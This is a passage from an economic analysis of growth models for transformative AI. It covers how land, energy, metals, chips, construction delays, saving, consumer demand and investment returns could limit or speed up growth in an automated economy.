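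Adoption is still uneven, even in programming. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI writes 29 percent of Python functions in the United States and a smaller share in other countries, based on a classifier trained to recognise AI-written code. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI wrote about 90 percent of pull requests by April 2026. The two measures are not directly comparable, but the wide gap suggests that many programmers could use AI far more than they do.

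Better AI checkers would remove one reason firms hesitate to adopt AI, and AI could help redesign the work itself, but old systems would still slow progress. In the company's newer code, adopting AI raised output by 44 percent. In code from before 2022, the estimated increase was 12 percent and statistically uncertain. New firms can avoid much of this problem by organising around AI from the start. They can spread AI quickly in markets where customers are free to switch, but they cannot easily replace a hospital network or a court system.

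## Land, energy, chips and the time it takes to build

Even if AI could do every task, check its own work and spread to every firm without delay, the economy would still need land, energy, metals and chips. In growth models, land can cap output because people cannot make more of it. Slow construction of power stations and chip factories only lowers the growth rate, since people can build more of them given time.

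### Land as a fixed factor

An input whose quantity cannot grow is a fixed factor. Trammell and Korinek add one, which they call land, to an economy in which machines can do all human work. In the long run, output is approximately

Y = A K^(1−n) N^n

where N is the amount of land and n is its share of income. Human work becomes a negligible fraction of what machines do, so the formula leaves it out. With n at 5 percent, doubling the machines raises output by 93 percent, compared with 27 percent in the Cobb-Douglas economy with α = 0.35.

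As in the earlier models, long-run growth equals TFP growth divided by one minus the exponent on capital. That exponent is now 1−n, so

growth of output = growth of A / n

If capital earned 95 percent of income, TFP growth of 1 percent a year would raise output by 20 percent a year. With today's capital share of about one-third, the same TFP growth raises output by only 1.5 percent a year, because inputs that people cannot accumulate earn the other two-thirds.

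The economy could take more than a century to reach 20 percent annual growth, though. Suppose full automation leaves the capital stock worth three years of output, people save 21 percent of their income, and 5 percent of capital wears out each year. Growth then starts at about 3 percent, reaches 6 percent after 50 years and takes a century to reach 10 percent. The capital stock grows slowly at first because machines produce little relative to their cost, and TFP growth of 1 percent a year raises that ratio only gradually. If machines instead produced their own value in ten months, growth would be 20 percent from the start.

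Land matters even less if machines also do research. The earlier condition for explosive growth still applies, with land's share, n, in place of labour's: f(research) × r / n > 1. At r = 0.32 and n = 0.05, machines would have to do only 16 percent of research to meet it.

Wages are more sensitive to land. Without land, wages rise if machines are even slightly imperfect substitutes for people. With a land share (n) of 5 percent and technology that improves only machines, wages rise only if the elasticity of substitution between people and machines (σ) is below 1/n, or 20. If machines are perfect substitutes, wages fall, and even if technology improved people and machines equally, wages would stay flat in the long run.

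### If land has no good substitute

The Cobb-Douglas form assumes that more machines can always make up for scarce land, as when builders add floors to a tower. If the elasticity of substitution between land and machines (σ) is below 1, land becomes a bottleneck. In the table, land initially earns 5 percent of income, and machines are then added while technology stays the same.

| Machines (start = 1) | Output at σ = 1 | Output at σ = 0.5 | Landowners' share at σ = 0.5 | Output at σ = 0.3 | Landowners' share at σ = 0.3 |
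|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.9 | 6.9 | 34% | 3.5 | 92% |
| 100 | 79 | 16.8 | 84% | 3.6 | almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 708 | 19.6 | 98% | 3.6 | almost 100% |

Adding machines can never raise output above 20 times its starting level at σ = 0.5, or 3.6 times at σ = 0.3. Near the ceiling, an extra machine adds almost nothing to output, and landowners receive nearly all income. Output then grows only as fast as inventors find ways to get more from the same land.

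Trammell and Korinek note that estimates of σ for energy are often well below 1 over short periods and rise over longer ones. They take this to suggest that natural resources' share of income has stayed low only because people kept learning to use them more efficiently. A share below 5 percent is therefore weak evidence that machines can easily replace resources. An economy growing at 20 percent a year would need those efficiency gains to come much faster than they do now.

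### How many doublings before resources run short

Trammell and Korinek think a hard resource limit is unlikely in the foreseeable future. The share of income going to natural resources is not rising noticeably. Sunlight delivers energy to the Earth's surface more than 5,000 times as fast as people use it. Rare-earth metals, which electronics need, exist in low concentrations throughout the Earth's crust, so supply depends mostly on having enough energy to mine and refine them.

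The energy margin is large, but fast growth would use it up quickly. If energy use grew in step with output, a 5,000-fold increase would take about 12 doublings, or 430 years at 2 percent growth, 47 years at 20 percent, and 12 years if the economy doubled every year. Using only 5 percent of the sunlight would leave room for eight doublings. Davidson and Hadshar (2025) calculate in *The Industrial Explosion* that even this 5 percent could run 100 trillion humanoid robots, about 12,000 per person, if each used as little power as a human body.

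Metals also leave room for several doublings. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), a series on how fast an automated economy could grow, estimates that mining copper, nickel, lead and zinc would require two to three times as much equipment per tonne as the best deposits ran out. This would slow growth only slightly, because mining is a small part of the economy. The fourth part of the series considers a solar power system about 55 times as large as today's world energy use. Even with very thin panels, it would need 884 million tonnes of copper, close to the known reserves of 980 million. Aluminium could replace some of the copper, and miners could use poorer ores. But copper mines already process about 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of metal, so poorer ores would require much more energy.

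Oil would run short much sooner. Binder estimates that building enough capital for an economy four times as large would largely exhaust oil reserves. Coal would last longer, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. A fast-growing economy would therefore have to replace most of its energy supply within its first few doublings.

### Hardware becomes the scarce input

Other physical inputs besides land could become scarce. Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka (2024), in *Hardware and software*, divide production into physical action and the instructions that guide it. Hardware includes muscles, machines, computers and robots. Software includes human thought and computer programs, including AI. Production needs both, and each is a poor substitute for the other, so better software cannot fully make up for a shortage of hardware.

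Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, use a simpler version:

Y = F(K, S), where S = G(H, AI)

K is physical capital, including computers and robots; S is software in the broad sense; and H is human thought. While some essential thinking still requires people, H and AI complement each other, and human thought can limit output. Once AI can do all the essential thinking, output no longer requires H, software can expand as fast as AI does, and hardware becomes the bottleneck.

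Suppose hardware earns 35 percent of income at first and the elasticity of substitution (σ) between hardware and software is 0.5. Ten times as much software raises output 2.4-fold, and hardware's share of income rises to 84 percent. Unlimited software raises output 2.9-fold, after which owners of hardware receive all the income and output grows only as fast as the stock of hardware.

Growiec and colleagues expect hardware's share to approach 100 percent, but this requires software to keep growing faster than hardware. If the two grew at the same rate, as the paper also assumes for the long run, their shares would stay constant. Software is likely to keep growing faster for some time, because copying a program is much faster than building a computer to run it.

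Unlike land, hardware can be used to make more hardware, so the long-run growth rate in this model depends on how long a set of factories, power stations and robots takes to build another set.

### How fast an industrial base could double

Binder calculates the economy's maximum growth rate from input-output tables, government records of what each industry buys from every other. For example, machine makers buy steel, and steel mills buy machines. For 398 US industries, Binder adds the equipment each one needs and how fast it wears out, and replaces all workers with robots and computers. Binder then finds the mix of industries that grows fastest if the economy reinvests everything it produces. In the linear model, this maximum rate is B − δ.

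Davidson and Hadshar make two simpler estimates. In the first, US factories produce about $2.6 trillion of value a year with $5.4 trillion of equipment and buildings, so they would take about two years to produce as much value as that capital is worth. (The paper prints "billions" instead of "trillions".) In the second, a $100,000 robot that does $240,000 of work a year pays for itself in five months.

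| Estimate | Assumptions | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Hadshar | Factories reinvest everything they produce | 2 years |
| Davidson and Hadshar | Robots pay for their own construction | 5 months, or 1–2 years if they need new factories |
| Binder | Machines run day and night, all output reinvested | 11 months |
| Binder | The same, with costlier mining and construction delays | 14 months |
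| Binder | The same, with almost half of output consumed | 26 months |

Davidson and Hadshar estimate a doubling time of about a year in their main text, because AI could run factories better and without breaks, but their appendix concludes with "a few years". For comparison, the number of industrial robots in the world last doubled in six years, and solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled in about two.

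Robots and computers are a small part of the cost in Binder's calculation. If both cost ten times as much, the doubling time would rise from 11 to 18 months. Redesigning production around machines could shorten the doubling time to between four and eight months, according to the central estimate in the third part of the series.

Energy is a more serious constraint. With today's technology, a solar power industry takes about 1.6 years to produce enough to replace itself, while machine-tool makers take a month. In Binder's main calculation, running the whole economy on solar power and batteries raises the doubling time from 11 to 18 months, even before construction delays. The 14-month figure in the table accounts for more expensive energy only by doubling the equipment that mining needs, so it is too optimistic for an economy without fossil fuels. The solar calculation includes only four hours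 of battery storage, and Binder agreed this was not enough after a reader objected. In a later essay, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder puts the doubling time without fossil fuels closer to two years than one.

The estimates also depend heavily on saving. The 14-month figure corresponds to a B of about 0.64 if 5 percent of capital wears out each year. With a saving rate of 21 percent, the linear model gives growth of only 8 percent a year, so output doubles every nine years.

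Today's economy also has the wrong mix of industries for rapid growth. Machinery is about 1 percent of US output but would be 17 percent in the fastest-growing mix. The second part of the series calculates the quickest transition to that mix that keeps consumption at its current level. With realistic construction delays, energy output doubles about four years after full automation and doubles again roughly two years later. At about today's saving rate, the first doubling takes around five years.

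### Why delays cost more when growth is fast

Construction delays slow growth because machines under construction produce nothing. If new capital takes T years to become useful, the growth rate g in the linear model becomes

g = sB e^(−gT) − δ

The extra term appears because today's new machines come from the smaller economy of T years ago. In the linear model, a two-year delay lowers growth from 3 to 2.6 percent in the slower example and from 19 to 13 percent in the faster one. With a five-year delay, the faster economy still grows at 10 percent. Delays therefore slow growth but cannot stop it as long as machines produce more than it takes to replace them.

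Building faster also costs more, because builders who want a factory in half the time need more cranes, more crews and more expensive suppliers. Economists call these extra expenses adjustment costs, and *GATE* (2025), a simulation model of AI and the economy, includes them for computing hardware and other capital. If each percentage point of growth made new machines 1 percent more expensive, 19 percent growth would fall to about 16 percent.

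Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that a robot factory takes six to nine months to build in China if money is not a constraint, and at least two years in most Western countries. Converting an existing car plant takes six to ten months. Manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Even with enough factories, production would be limited to about 500,000 robots a year by the supply of precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb.

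Suppose demand for humanoid robots soared at the end of 2027 because they could suddenly do most manual work. Denain and Rivière think manufacturers could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. These estimates assume that people still run the factories, and they exclude any help from robots in building more robots. Past emergencies broadly support these estimates. During the Second World War, annual growth in US fighter production rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold. But synthetic rubber, which started from almost nothing, took four years to become a full industry despite massive government funding.

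### Power lines, chips and permits

AI already depends on slow construction. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026). Kitson's *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the International Energy Agency (IEA) projected about 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030. That would be growth of 16 percent a year.

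The projected total is only about 3 percent of world electricity demand, so delivering the power is harder than generating it. O'Sullivan (2026) reports in *Data centers and AI* that a data centre takes two or three years to build, but a high-voltage line or substation takes roughly twice as long. O'Sullivan also reports that 93 large AI data centres now under construction will need about 50 gigawatts, as much as Great Britain uses at its peak.

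*IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (Asianet Newsable, 2026) reports that the IEA lists power equipment, memory chips and chip packaging among the shortages. Packaging joins processors and memory into a working unit, so a shortage of it can leave finished chips unusable. These shortages cause delays rather than permanent limits, since manufacturers can build more packaging plants and transformer factories.

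These constraints may still slow AI considerably. If sales of AI computing power keep growing at their recent pace, they will increase almost 100-fold in five years, while the IEA expects data centres' electricity use to only double. Both can happen only if chips become far more energy-efficient.

Chips are also a weak point in Binder's estimates. A reader of the first part objected that advanced chip factories are so complex and slow to build that they could hold back the expansion. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, so it could build many factories in advance, but he conceded that he had not studied this in detail. Even with that small share, a chip shortage could still slow growth when σ is low, because every robot needs a chip. In addition, the input-output tables describe whole industries, so they could hide a shortage of one specialised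 machine.

Local opposition can add to the delays. On 3 November 2026, US voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in 10 states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that opponents cited electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

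Binder doubts that regulation could stop an automated economy, because construction would move to places that allow it and those places would become much richer. This is plausible for data centres, which can serve customers from far away. Power lines are harder to move because a new line may need permission from every district it crosses, so a few refusals can delay power to a whole region.

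## Saving, demand and what capital earns

Companies build power stations, chip factories and robots only if investors expect to earn enough from them. How fast an automated economy grows therefore depends on what one more unit of capital earns, how much of their income people save, and whether anyone wants to buy what the machines produce.

### What one more unit of capital earns

As capital accumulates, the net return falls in the Solow economy but stays at B − δ in the linear model. If technology also improves machines, the return rises. In the earlier example in which B grows 10 percent a year, the net return rises from 35 percent to 162 percent over 15 years.

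Those gains go only to capital that improves along with the technology, such as a robot that gets better software. A chip does not get faster after someone buys it. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power a dollar buys has recently grown 49 percent a year. At that rate, a new chip loses a third of its value in twelve months, and its owner has to earn that much back before making any profit.

Another scarce input, such as land, can lower the return again. Owners of software face a similar risk. Growiec and colleagues find that AI's share of income may rise sharply when transformative AI arrives, then shrink towards zero as computers and robots become the scarce input. The size of the temporary gain depends on how much of the existing equipment designed for people can also be operated by AI.

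### How saving divides the gains

The return can also be high for a while because machines take time to build. Take the economy from the section on tasks, with 100 workers, 300 machines and an elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) of 0.5. Machines do half the tasks at first and then suddenly become able to do half of the rest.

| Stage | Machines | Output | Gross return on a machine | Total wages |
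|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 300 | 300 | 25% | 225 |
| Right after it | 300 | 400 | 100% | 100 |
| Savers add machines until the return is 50% | 797 | 752 | 50% | 353 |
| Savers add machines until the return is 25% | 1,500 | 1,000 | 25% | 625 |

Right after the change, a machine earns four times as much as before and wages fall by more than half. Each machine that savers add then lowers the return and raises wages. If they keep investing until the return is back at 25 percent, wages end up at almost three times their original level. If they stop when the return is 50 percent, wages end up only 57 percent above that level, and if they stop at 69 percent, wages only return to it.

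Standard growth models predict that the return to capital eventually falls back to its level before automation. They treat savers as a single household that lives forever and keeps investing as long as capital earns more than the household requires to delay spending. In *Uneven Growth*, Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022) assume instead that families build up fortunes and eventually lose or divide them. In their model, people hold more capital in the long run only if the return stays higher. Automation therefore raises the return to wealth permanently, wages can stagnate, and wealth becomes more concentrated because fortunes grow faster while they last.

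More saving helps workers in this way only while some essential tasks still require human labor. In the linear model, an extra machine does not raise wages, because workers and machines can replace each other in every task.

### Can saving fall fast enough to stop an explosion?

People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, and less saving means fewer new machines. Trammell and Korinek ask whether this could stop growth from accelerating. They use the standard rule for how households that plan ahead spread their consumption over time:

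growth of consumption = (return to capital − ρ) / η

Here ρ is impatience, the return people need to be willing to wait a year, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With ρ at 2 percent and η at 2, a return of 35 percent makes consumption grow by 16.5 percent a year, and a return of 162 percent makes it grow by 80 percent.

The saving rate falls as machines improve, but it stays above 1/η. In a linear economy with these preferences, where 1/η is 50 percent, people save 54 percent of output when B is 0.4, and the rate falls towards 50 percent as B rises. If η were 5, the rate would fall from 29 percent towards 20 percent.

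As long as η has an upper limit, a rising return keeps raising the growth rate of consumption, and output has to grow to match. Lower saving can slow the explosion but can prevent it only if η rises without limit, and fast enough, as people get richer. To hold consumption growth at 16.5 percent while the return goes from 35 to 162 percent, η would have to increase from 2 to almost 10 and keep increasing after that, which means people would need to become nearly indifferent to having more.

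The rule also assumes that whoever owns the capital plans far ahead. Trammell and Korinek note that wage earners currently save less than people who live off capital, so automation could raise saving by shifting income to owners. But saving falls if retired people own most of the capital and spend it. In *Robots Are Us*, a model by Benzell and colleagues that Imas discusses in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, automation lowers the wages from which people save, so the capital stock shrinks and later generations end up poorer despite better technology. Sachs et al. reach a similar result. Lower wages are probably a more realistic reason for saving to fall than a sudden loss of interest in consumption.

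### Who buys the output?

Growth models usually assume that someone will buy whatever the economy can produce. Rungcharoenkitkul (2026), in *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, drops that assumption. The paper comes from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution that serves central banks, and BIS's *Progress and peril* (2026) describes how such a bottleneck develops:

1. AI takes over more tasks. Income moves from workers, who spend most of it, to owners of capital, who spend less.
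2. Owners put much of that income into more AI, so investment takes up a growing share of output and consumption a shrinking share.
3. Inventors earn their money by selling to consumers, so the reward for automating the next task falls as the consumer market shrinks.
4. Firms see this coming and stop investing in new automation, even though the technology would allow it.

The BIS simulated four scenarios. The last column of the table gives the natural rate of interest, roughly the real rate at which the economy neither overheats nor slumps.

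| Scenario | Growth | Natural rate of interest |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 2% a year | Unchanged |
| Bounded productivity boost | Permanently higher by a constant amount | Rises |
| Transformative AI | Keeps accelerating | Rises |
| Demand bottleneck | Rises, then falls below 2% | Rises, then falls below its starting level |

However, consumption can fall as a share of output without the market for consumer goods shrinking. If consumption falls from 79 to 40 percent of output while output doubles, consumers still buy about as much as before. An inventor's reward then falls only relative to costs that grow with the economy, such as the price of computing power for research.

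Investment is also a form of demand. A company that buys a robot is a customer of the robot maker, and an inventor can sell that company a better robot without involving consumers. The BIS cites estimates that AI-related investment added about one percentage point to US growth in 2025. The BIS varies its assumption about how much innovation relies on consumers, and the bottleneck appears only in scenarios where that reliance is strong.

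But owners presumably build machines because they want to consume more eventually. Under Trammell and Korinek's rule, owners do consume more, and their consumption grows faster when capital earns more. Customers would therefore remain scarce only if owners ran out of things they want. That is also the condition under which falling saving could stop an explosion.

Imas calculates what might happen if owners already had nearly all they wanted to buy. In his short-run model, firms produce only what people buy. Workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and owners spend 20 cents, and both also do some basic spending that does not depend on income. With basic spending of 38 and a labour share of 60 percent, output is 100. If the labour share falls to 5 percent and cheaper goods raise basic spending only to 40, output drops to 52, although the economy could produce far more. The result depends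 heavily on how much basic spending rises. If cheaper goods raised it to 80, output would not fall even with a labour share of zero.

This version leaves out investment. When Imas adds it, keeping output at 100 requires investment to rise from 15 to more than 50 percent of output. Interest rates would have to fall to encourage that much investment, but they can fall only so far because people can hold cash instead. Imas still thinks AI is unlikely to shrink the economy, because automation will probably be gradual, people keep finding new things to want, and governments would respond, for example by giving everyone a stake in a public investment fund.

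The linear model gives another reason for doubt, because machines that earn enough to cause explosive growth would also give owners a reason to keep buying them. Investing more than half of output is roughly what owners choose if the return stays at 35 percent, as in the earlier example with 54 percent saving. It would be implausible if each new machine earned less than the last.

Firms may automate too much even if demand doesn't collapse. In *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), a firm that replaces workers saves their wages but bears only part of the loss when those workers stop spending. With ten equal firms, its rivals bear nine-tenths of the loss. Better AI strengthens the incentive to automate, because a firm that produces more can also take customers from its rivals. But the model exaggerates the problem for the economy as a whole, because in the model spending depends on workers' income and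 better machines only lower prices.

### Human services and what growth is for

Customers may also prefer to buy things that machines do not provide. Trammell and Korinek cite Korinek's conjecture that people will still want humans for childcare, sport, the arts, religious services and deciding which values AI should follow. They add that spending on horses and sailboats has varied with taste and technology but has not approached zero, even though cars and motorboats replaced them for most purposes long ago.

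Such preferences can slow measured growth, because statisticians weight each product's growth by its share of spending. Suppose machine-made output grows 30 percent a year and human services do not grow. The economy then grows 15 percent a year if human services make up half of spending, but 3 percent if they make up 90 percent. Moll and Imas therefore list continued high spending on automated products among the conditions for double-digit growth.

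In *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026), the economist Diane Coyle writes that most studies are about how much AI will raise productivity, and few are about what the extra productivity will be for. She argues that growth comes from problems people still want to solve, and that a technology that solves a problem completely becomes a small part of the economy. Between the mid-nineteenth and late twentieth centuries, the time people had to work to pay for an hour of good reading light fell from three hours to under half a second. Electricity generation is now only about 2 percent of UK output, and printing 0.5 percent. Coyle expects AI's share of the economy to shrink in the same way, while more of the value comes from trust, relationships and handmade goods.

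Her argument fits what happened to computers, whose share of income fell as they improved. It is less convincing for machines that can do everything. Electric light created new wants that only people could satisfy, such as evening entertainment, but Trammell and Korinek point out that people have a finite set of abilities, so machines that match all of them could also do any new job. Value would then move only to work that people want because a human does it. How much they would spend on such work is hard to predict, because no society has yet had the choice.

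### Nordhaus's tests

In 2021, the economist William Nordhaus proposed six tests for whether an economic singularity is approaching, meaning a point after which growth rises rapidly because improvements in information technology keep building on each other. He concluded that one was not near. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* keeps three of the tests and adds others, with results from July 2026.

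| Nordhaus's test | Expected before a singularity | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution between capital and labour | σ above 1 | Most estimates at or below 1; Stanford does not track it |
| Productivity growth | Speeds up | No break from recent levels |
| Capital share | Rises towards 100% | Still rising, about 47% |
| Capital relative to output | Rises | Dropped, because the direction is unclear |
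| Information technology's share of capital | Rises | Rising |
| Productivity growth missing from official statistics | Rises | No regular data |

Stanford dropped the ratio of capital to output because it could rise or fall. Companies may build many data centres before the centres produce much, which would raise the ratio. But once machines drive growth, each machine produces more and the ratio falls. In the linear model the ratio equals 1/B, so it falls from 2.5 years of output to 0.6 as B rises from 0.40 to 1.67.

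Of Stanford's twelve indicators, two count as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild evidence and six as neutral. The two strong ones are the capital share and the share of business assets made up of software and research. Both deserve some scepticism because Stanford compares each indicator with what its earlier fluctuations would produce if its trend had stopped in 2010. A series that was already rising before modern AI can therefore score highly by continuing to rise, and the capital share has been rising since about 2001. Computers and related devices have also regained the share of business equipment they last had in the early 2000s, but no growth explosion followed then.

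One of the new indicators is closer to what the models require. It measures how much of each dollar spent on a product goes to owners of capital instead of workers, across the whole supply chain. At 100 percent, machines would be making machines without human help. For electronics the figure is flat or slightly falling, so there is no sign yet of the self-replication that drives growth in the linear model.

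A higher capital share of income does not necessarily mean new capital earns more. If capital is still worth about three years of output, a share of 47 percent implies a gross return of about 16 percent, compared with 11.7 percent in the Solow example. But some of that income may pay to replace equipment that wears out faster, and some may be monopoly profit that one more machine would not earn.

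### What interest rates say about expected growth

If investors expected an explosion, they might reveal it before it showed up in output. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, turn the consumption rule around:

real interest rate = ρ + η × expected growth of consumption

People who expect to be much richer in ten years want to spend some of that money now, so they borrow more and save less, which raises interest rates. An increase in expected growth from 2 to 10 percent raises the rate by 8 percentage points at η = 1 and by 16 at η = 2. Fear of extinction also raises rates, because saving is less attractive to people who may not live to spend the money. A 1 percent yearly risk adds about one percentage point.

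Real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low when Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made the argument. They concluded that either transformative AI was decades away or financial markets were badly underestimating it.

By August 2026, real yields on five- and ten-year US government bonds were clearly above their near-zero levels of the 2010s, as Poleg shows in *5- and 10-year real interest rates*. Stanford counts the ten-year rate as only mild evidence because it is still within its historical range. If the rate reflected 10 percent growth for even half of the next decade, it would be at least 4 percentage points higher than if it reflected 2 percent growth throughout.

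Government debt and the expectation that central banks will keep rates high after the 2026 oil shock may also have contributed to the increase, according to the BIS. Building data centres raises rates too, since companies compete to borrow the same savings. This pressure shows that firms want to invest, but not that households expect to become rich. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates, investment, productivity, prices, and more?* describes AI's overall effect on the economy so far as moderate.

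Economists also disagree about whether interest rates would rise at all. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. If growth brings valuable new products, such as life-extending treatments, people may prefer to save so they can afford them later.

Two models by Caleb Maresca, which differ in their details, predict opposite changes in interest rates. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) assumes that households which are wealthier when transformative AI arrives will control more of its labour. Households therefore compete for wealth, which pushes one-year interest rates up to between 10 and 16 percent, while they accept lower earnings on capital. In his newer model, featured in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2 to 11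 percent, but the rate on safe assets falls to near zero. The extra return on shares over safe assets rises from 6 percent to more than 20. Capital could therefore earn a great deal while government bonds paid almost nothing, so low bond yields would be weak evidence against transformative AI.

### What AI investment has earned so far

Companies' spending shows high expectations more clearly than bond yields do. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on capital projects in 2025 and that analysts expect about twice that in 2026. Reuters' *AI boom poses new financial stability risks, BIS head says* (2026) cites industry forecasts that global AI investment could grow from about $500 billion to as much as $4 trillion by 2030.

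Suppose firms invest $1 trillion, half of it in chips that lose a third of their value each year and half in buildings and power equipment that lose 5 percent. To earn the 6.7 percent net return in the Solow example, they would need about $260 billion a year in revenue after running costs.

The BIS finds that spending commitments are so far growing faster than the firms' earnings and the cash left over from their operations, and that some firms are borrowing to make up the difference. Borrowing is normal early in a large construction project, and it does not mean that the data centres already running are losing money. Wachter and Wachter argue that the firms risk bankruptcy unless profits grow in line with their spending, and they estimate the size of the productivity boom that the investment implies.

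Firms may also invest for reasons largely unrelated to what the average machine will earn. If only a few companies can win the market, each has an incentive to outspend the others, even if this lowers the total return. *The AI investment race*, another BIS working paper, estimates that this competition raises investment about 50 percent above the level best for society. The BIS compares the AI boom with those in canals in the 1830s, railways in the 1840s and the internet in the late 1990s, when useful technologies attracted more money than they could earn back and recessions followed.

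Revenue can also overstate demand. Chip makers and large technology firms buy stakes in AI laboratories, which commit to buying chips or computing power from them. The BIS finds that these circular deals account for a sizeable share of the sector's financing and expected revenue, so some of the apparent earnings from AI investment are the investors' own money coming back to them.

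## What the model families predict, side by side

Growth models of transformative AI fall into four families, which differ mainly in what they allow an economy to accumulate.

| Family | What can accumulate | What stays scarce | Decisive parameter | Growth | Return to capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or robot models | Machines that do all the work of people | Nothing, unless the model includes land | B, the yearly output of one unit of capital | Constant at sB − δ, or rising if machines keep improving | Stays at B − δ |
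| Task models with weak links | Machines, but only for automated tasks | People, for the remaining tasks | σ between tasks, and how fast f rises | One-time gains until machines can do every essential task | Jumps after automation, then falls as people build more machines |
| Research-feedback models | Machines, AI researchers and ideas | Easy ideas, experiments and human research tasks | Returns to research (r), and f in research | Explodes or fades, depending on the feedback | Rises for as long as growth accelerates |
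| Large simulations | Computing power and other capital | Tasks that AI cannot do yet | The assumed pace of automation | From 2.4 to more than 20 percent a year | Rises modestly in the one simulation that reports it in detail |

The first three families predict very different outcomes if AI learns to do half of today's cognitive tasks at almost no cost. Cognitive work earns about one-third of all income, so these tasks make up one-sixth of the economy and a quarter of all human work.

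The linear model adds machine work and human work together, so extra bookkeeping can make up for a shortage of electricians. Growth settles at sB − δ, as it would if AI could do every task. In the slower of the earlier examples, that is 3 percent a year with a net return of 35 percent. The linear model is therefore a poor guide until machines can do nearly everything. In the less extreme Cobb-Douglas version, capital's exponent rises from one-third to one-half, and growth rises from 2 to 2.6 percent.

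In a task model with σ at 0.5, automating some of the tasks raises output by 20 percent if nothing else changes. Output rises by 41 percent if the people who did those tasks move into the remaining jobs, and by 78 percent once saving also restores the old ratio of capital to output. The gross return to capital roughly doubles when the workers move, then falls back to normal as people build more machines. Spread over twenty years, the 78 percent gain would add about 3 percentage points to annual growth, which would then return to its old pace.

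In Davidson and colleagues' research model, AI would do about 25 percent of the work, well above the threshold of 13 percent, so growth would explode. But this assumes AI labour can make up for scarce human researchers. If σ is below 1 and automation stops at half of cognitive tasks, the people doing the other half limit research, and the economy again gets only a one-time gain.

### The same formula with different inputs

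The lowest well-known forecast comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu. In an article for a general audience, Acemoglu (2024) argued that neither theory nor data supported predictions such as Goldman Sachs's that generative AI would raise world output by 7 percent in a decade. He makes his own estimate by multiplying the share of the economy made up of tasks AI can affect, the share of those tasks worth automating, the cost saving on each, and labour's share of their value. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel replied the same year, using the same formula with higher inputs. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* shows both sets of inputs side by side.

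| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy that AI can affect | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks worth automating | 23% | 50% |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of value | 53.5% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |
| TFP gain per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points |

The tenfold gap comes from moderate disagreements that multiply. Aghion and Bunel's inputs are 3, 2.2, 1.5 and 1.07 times as high as Acemoglu's.

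Newer data suggest that Acemoglu's total is too low. For mid-2026, Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI affects 14 percent of tasks, that people use it in 10 percent of the cases where it could help, and that it lowers costs by about 30 percent (0.35 in logarithms). With a labour share of 60 percent, the formula gives a TFP gain of 0.3 percent since 2024. That is almost half of Acemoglu's ten-year total in about two years, and AI is much more capable now than when he wrote. However, the cost savings figure is partly an assumption, because it comes from trials and leading firms rather than the whole economy.

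The formula also caps the gain it can predict, because no input can exceed 100 percent. With a labour share of 57 percent, the largest possible gain is 57 percent, or 4.6 percent a year for a decade. The formula is an approximation for small changes and leaves out machines that build machines and AI that does research, so it cannot show whether explosive growth is possible.

### Simulations driven by computing power

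Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, asked whether world output could grow by more than 30 percent a year before 2100. He argues that for most of the past 10,000 years, higher output supported more people, who had more ideas, which sped up growth. That loop broke when people in richer countries started having fewer children. AI could restore it, because an economy can turn output directly into machines that do the work of people. According to Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Davidson tentatively put the probability of such growth at 30 percent if sufficiently advanced AI arrives.

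Davidson's 2023 model estimates the speed of the transition. In the model, the tasks AI can do depend on the computing power and software available for training, and a richer economy can invest more in both. His central estimate was that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do a fifth of cognitive tasks to all of them. Newer models have largely replaced it, but many keep the link between computing power and automation.

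GATE, the simulation that Epoch AI released in 2025, is one of these. In Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth may exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks, while growth above 30 percent requires AI to automate about 50 to 70 percent. Epoch AI's researchers write that they were surprised to see effects this large so long before full automation.

GATE can produce these rates even though it includes weak links (σ is about 0.6), because a one-time gain can cause very fast growth if it arrives quickly. If AI does 30 percent of tasks almost for free and the workers it replaces move into the other 70 percent, effective labour can rise at most 2.5-fold. If capital keeps up, this gain raises output by 20 percent a year when it takes five years, but by only 3 percent a year when it takes thirty.

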